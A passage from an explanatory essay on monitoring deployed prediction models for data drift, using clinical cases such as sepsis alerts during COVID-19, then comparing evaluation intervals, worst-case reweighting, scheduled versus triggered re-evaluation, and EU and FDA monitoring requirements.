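If the algorithm had gone on flagging 48.4% of cases, as in 2016, the lower frequency of hospital stays and deaths in 2020 (2.97%) would have reduced the share of flags that were correct to 14.4%. The actual share was almost exactly that, so the lower frequency accounts for nearly the whole drop. This explains why retraining the algorithm without the inputs that had shifted did not help. Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years, so an evaluator who tracked only accuracy would have missed the drop, even though a clinic that phones every high-risk patient would have made more unnecessary calls.

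Stable scores are more informative when the data are known to have changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) uses a registry of intensive care units in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 links between patients' characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between earlier and later years. A model fitted to the earlier patients still ranked later ones by risk about as well as before, but it began to overestimate how many would die. The paper's explanation for the stable ranking is that the changes partly cancelled out. This is evidence of robustness, but future changes may not cancel out.

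A model can have a long stable record and still face a fairly high risk of harmful shifts. Suppose these shifts occur at random, with the same probability every month. After 12 months without one, we can rule out only probabilities above 22% a month at the usual 95% confidence level. After 36 months, the limit is 8%, because at that probability the chance of seeing no shifts would be about 5% (0.92³⁶). The calculation also assumes that the future resembles the past, which may not hold if a new kind of shift appears. A stability horizon, which records how long a model stayed acceptable, has the same limitation.

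### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts in the weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. In the eight weeks before the first case, the model produced alerts for 9% or 10% of patients each day. That share rose to 21% three weeks after the first case and 23% five weeks after.

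Part of this increase came from a fall in the number of patients, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share of patients with an alert would still have risen to 14%. But alerts also rose by 43%, to 1,363 a day. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

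The case is good evidence that a model's behavior can change quickly after a stable period, but it doesn't show that the model became less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the additional alerts may have been correct because the remaining patients were sicker on average. The researchers point out that even correct alerts could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

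### The cost of waiting

The Michigan nurses noticed the problem within a month. With an evaluation every 90 days, a sudden change at a random time goes unseen for 45 days on average. In general, with D days between evaluations, the average wait is D/2, and

extra errors = rise in error rate × cases per day × D/2

Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases a day and its error rate suddenly rises by five percentage points, causing 50 extra errors a day. The last column of the table adds 30 days for the correct answers to arrive and 14 days to repair or replace the model.

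| Time between evaluations | Average wait | Extra errors during the wait | Extra errors until the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 9,125 | 11,325 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 2,250 | 4,450 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 750 | 2,950 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 175 | 2,375 |

Going from yearly to quarterly evaluations prevents 6,875 errors, while going from monthly to weekly prevents only 575. With evaluations that frequent, most of the remaining errors happen while people wait for answers or work on the repair, so speeding up those steps would help more than evaluating more often. The figures also assume that the first evaluation after the change detects it, which requires a large enough test.

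Undetected incremental drift does less harm than sudden drift over the same period. If the error rate rises steadily by five points over a year, starting just after an evaluation, the model makes about 555 extra errors in the next 90 days. A sudden rise of five points on the same day would cause 4,500. But after 90 days the steady rise amounts to only 1.2 points, which a test of ordinary size would probably miss.

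Evaluations cost money too, so there is a best interval. If one evaluation costs K, sudden shifts happen m times a year, and each day of an unnoticed shift costs L, then

yearly cost = K × 365/D + m × L × D/2

The total cost is lowest when the two terms are equal, at D = √(730 × K / (m × L)). With K at $5,000, one shift a year (m = 1), and 50 extra errors a day costing $20 each (L = $1,000), the best interval is about 60 days. If each error cost four times as much, it would be about 30 days. The hardest number to estimate is m, because past stability is weak evidence of how often new kinds of shift will occur.

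For AI agents, the cost of an evaluation, K, can be high. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* estimates that compiling one leaderboard of nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, and that a single run of an expensive agent on one benchmark can cost up to $2,829. For routine tests, it recommends using only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserves the ranking of agents, but small sets of tasks predict an agent's full score much less well when the scaffold is new. The paper therefore reserves full runs for the first evaluation, for monitoring drift and for major changes in capability. A shortened test can help a buyer choose between agents, but it is less suitable for checking whether one agent's success rate has fallen.

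### Searching for the worst plausible shift

Even frequent evaluation finds a problem only after it has started. An alternative is to evaluate the model once, before release, and search the results for the shift that would harm it most. Subbaswamy and colleagues developed their reweighting method to do this.

The evaluator first divides the variables into groups. The immutable variables Z, such as patients' ages, keep their old frequencies. The mutable variables W, such as whether a doctor orders a certain test, may become more or less common among patients with the same Z. All other variables keep their old relationship to W and Z. The method then looks for the part of the old data, making up a share q of the whole, on which the model does worst. With μ(W, Z) as the model's expected loss for given values of W and Z, the worst-case risk is

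R(q) = max over h of E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)] / q, where 0 ≤ h ≤ 1 and E[h(W, Z) | Z] = q

Here h is the probability of selecting a case with those values. The second condition means the selection takes the same share of every patient group, so it can't produce a high risk merely by picking older patients.

In an invented example with one patient group, doctors order a blood test for 20% of patients. The model is wrong about 25% of the patients who have the test and 5% of the others, so its overall error rate is 9%. The worst half of the data contains all the tested patients, who make up 40% of that half and raise its error rate to 13%. The worst fifth contains only tested patients, so its error rate is 25%. Selecting a smaller fraction q of the data allows for a larger shift, since no kind of case can become more than 1/q times as common.

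Subbaswamy and colleagues applied this to a model that diagnoses sepsis, using records from a hospital where doctors ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients. They kept patients' demographics and the frequency of sepsis fixed and let test orders vary. Accuracy was lowest when doctors tested widely instead of selectively, but even doubling the testing rate reduced it only slightly. They then checked the result at a second hospital with similar patients and a testing rate of 23%. The model's accuracy there was close to the worst-case estimate.

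The check is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of hospitals in the same network. Subbaswamy and colleagues also knew the second hospital's testing rate and chose q = 0.39 to match it. Someone evaluating a model before release would have to guess how much testing rates might change. Choosing a very small q to be safe works poorly, because the estimate then depends on few cases and the result approaches the error rate on the kind of patient the model handles worst, which would make almost any model look unacceptable.

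The choice of which variables to vary matters at least as much. An analysis that varies the tests but keeps the patients fixed can't show how a model will perform when a pandemic changes the patients. Reweighting the 2018 records to vary the mix of patients would have shown how the model performs on more severely ill people, but not on people with COVID-19, because the records included none.

The worst-case search estimates how a model would do under a shift that someone has specified, whether or not it ever happens. Repeated evaluation measures how the model does under the shift that did happen, including one that nobody thought of. I would not treat a good result on one as a substitute for the other, but the search can reduce the work of monitoring. If the hospital in the invented example can't accept an error rate above 13%, it can count blood tests every day, which requires no correct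 answers, and re-evaluate the model as their share approaches 40%.

### Calendar or trigger

A daily count like this is a trigger, a signal to run an evaluation outside the regular schedule. Triggers can include changed inputs, a new version of the model, or an alarm from a monitor that tracks errors. A new version is the simplest trigger because it has a release date, if the supplier announces it.

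In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study changes in the inputs to a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. To avoid waiting for outcomes, they compared the model's outputs for patients from the latest 14 days with those for earlier patients. They detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. They did detect one at another hospital, where the number of times two other blood tests were done had changed, and the model's performance got worse for several groups of patients. A list of equipment changes would therefore have been an unreliable way to decide when to re-evaluate the model.

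Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model after a detected shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. But they seem to have chosen the alarm threshold and other settings using the same 18 months of data on which they compared the methods, so a hospital that had to choose these settings in advance might do less well.

*When to Retrain* (2026) is less favorable to triggers. It recommends a fixed schedule by default for models that stay unchanged between updates, and triggers only where drift is known to recur slowly enough for the available budget to keep up. It also warns that false alarms can use up the budget before any real drift arrives, especially in tasks such as fraud detection, where one class is very rare.

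*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that which method is better depends on whether drift harms the model. On data streams without drift, the triggered method never retrained the model, while the scheduled method retrained it three times unnecessarily. The triggered method also used the fewest resources when the language of the inputs changed with little effect on the model. When drift did make the model worse, the triggered method responded late and did too little.

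*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) sets the cost of retraining a model at 5 units and the cost of recalibrating it, which means adjusting its predicted probabilities, at 1. Over nine years, yearly retraining totaled 45 units and gave an average AUC of 66.1%. A triggered policy totaled 12 units and gave 64.1%, while yearly recalibration alone totaled 9 and gave 60.8%. The paper describes the 12 units as one retraining and two recalibrations, which should add up to 7. With either total, the triggered policy used less than a third of the units of yearly retraining, and its average AUC was two points lower.

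These papers mostly compare ways of deciding when to retrain. An unnecessary evaluation usually takes fewer resources than an unnecessary retraining and can't make the model worse, so triggers for evaluation can be more sensitive than triggers for retraining. Singh and colleagues warn that people start to ignore alarms about negligible shifts, so the triggers shouldn't be too sensitive.

Spending less on the monitor can also make it miss declines. Li tested a monitor in which a cheap judge scores the answers and a strong judge checks more of them when something looks wrong. One version cost 28% as much as having the strong judge check everything, but it missed a mild decline in 53% of the runs, compared with 2% for full checking.

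The three surgical models show why one schedule doesn't suit every model. Over ten years, monitoring of their predicted probabilities indicated that the model for deaths needed recalibrating twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for readmissions six times. For both pneumonia and readmissions, two of those recalibrations came in 2020. A fixed schedule is still useful alongside triggers, because triggers based on inputs can't detect a pure concept shift. The longest acceptable interval depends on how much harm waiting would do, and triggers can bring the next evaluation forward.

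### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act's *Article 72* requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on their performance after sale. High-risk is a legal category that includes systems used in hiring. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Its purpose, under the definition that accompanies the Act's *Chapter IX*, is to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. This is broad enough to cover changes in the data and in the model, though the definition doesn't mention either.

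The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, with a partial exception for monitoring. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the monitoring duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to high-risk AI covered by certain EU product laws.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more explicit about drift. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is not binding. As quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft warns that the performance of AI-enabled devices "may change or degrade over time" and advises manufacturers to have a monitoring plan. According to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by the law firm Fenwick, manufacturers would use these plans to look for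 causes such as shifts in input data.

In the draft, the FDA treats changing data as a reason to monitor a device, while a changed model can be a reason to review it again. A manufacturer can agree on a plan for future changes with the FDA in advance, then document minor changes internally if they stay within the plan. Other changes need a focused review or a new application.
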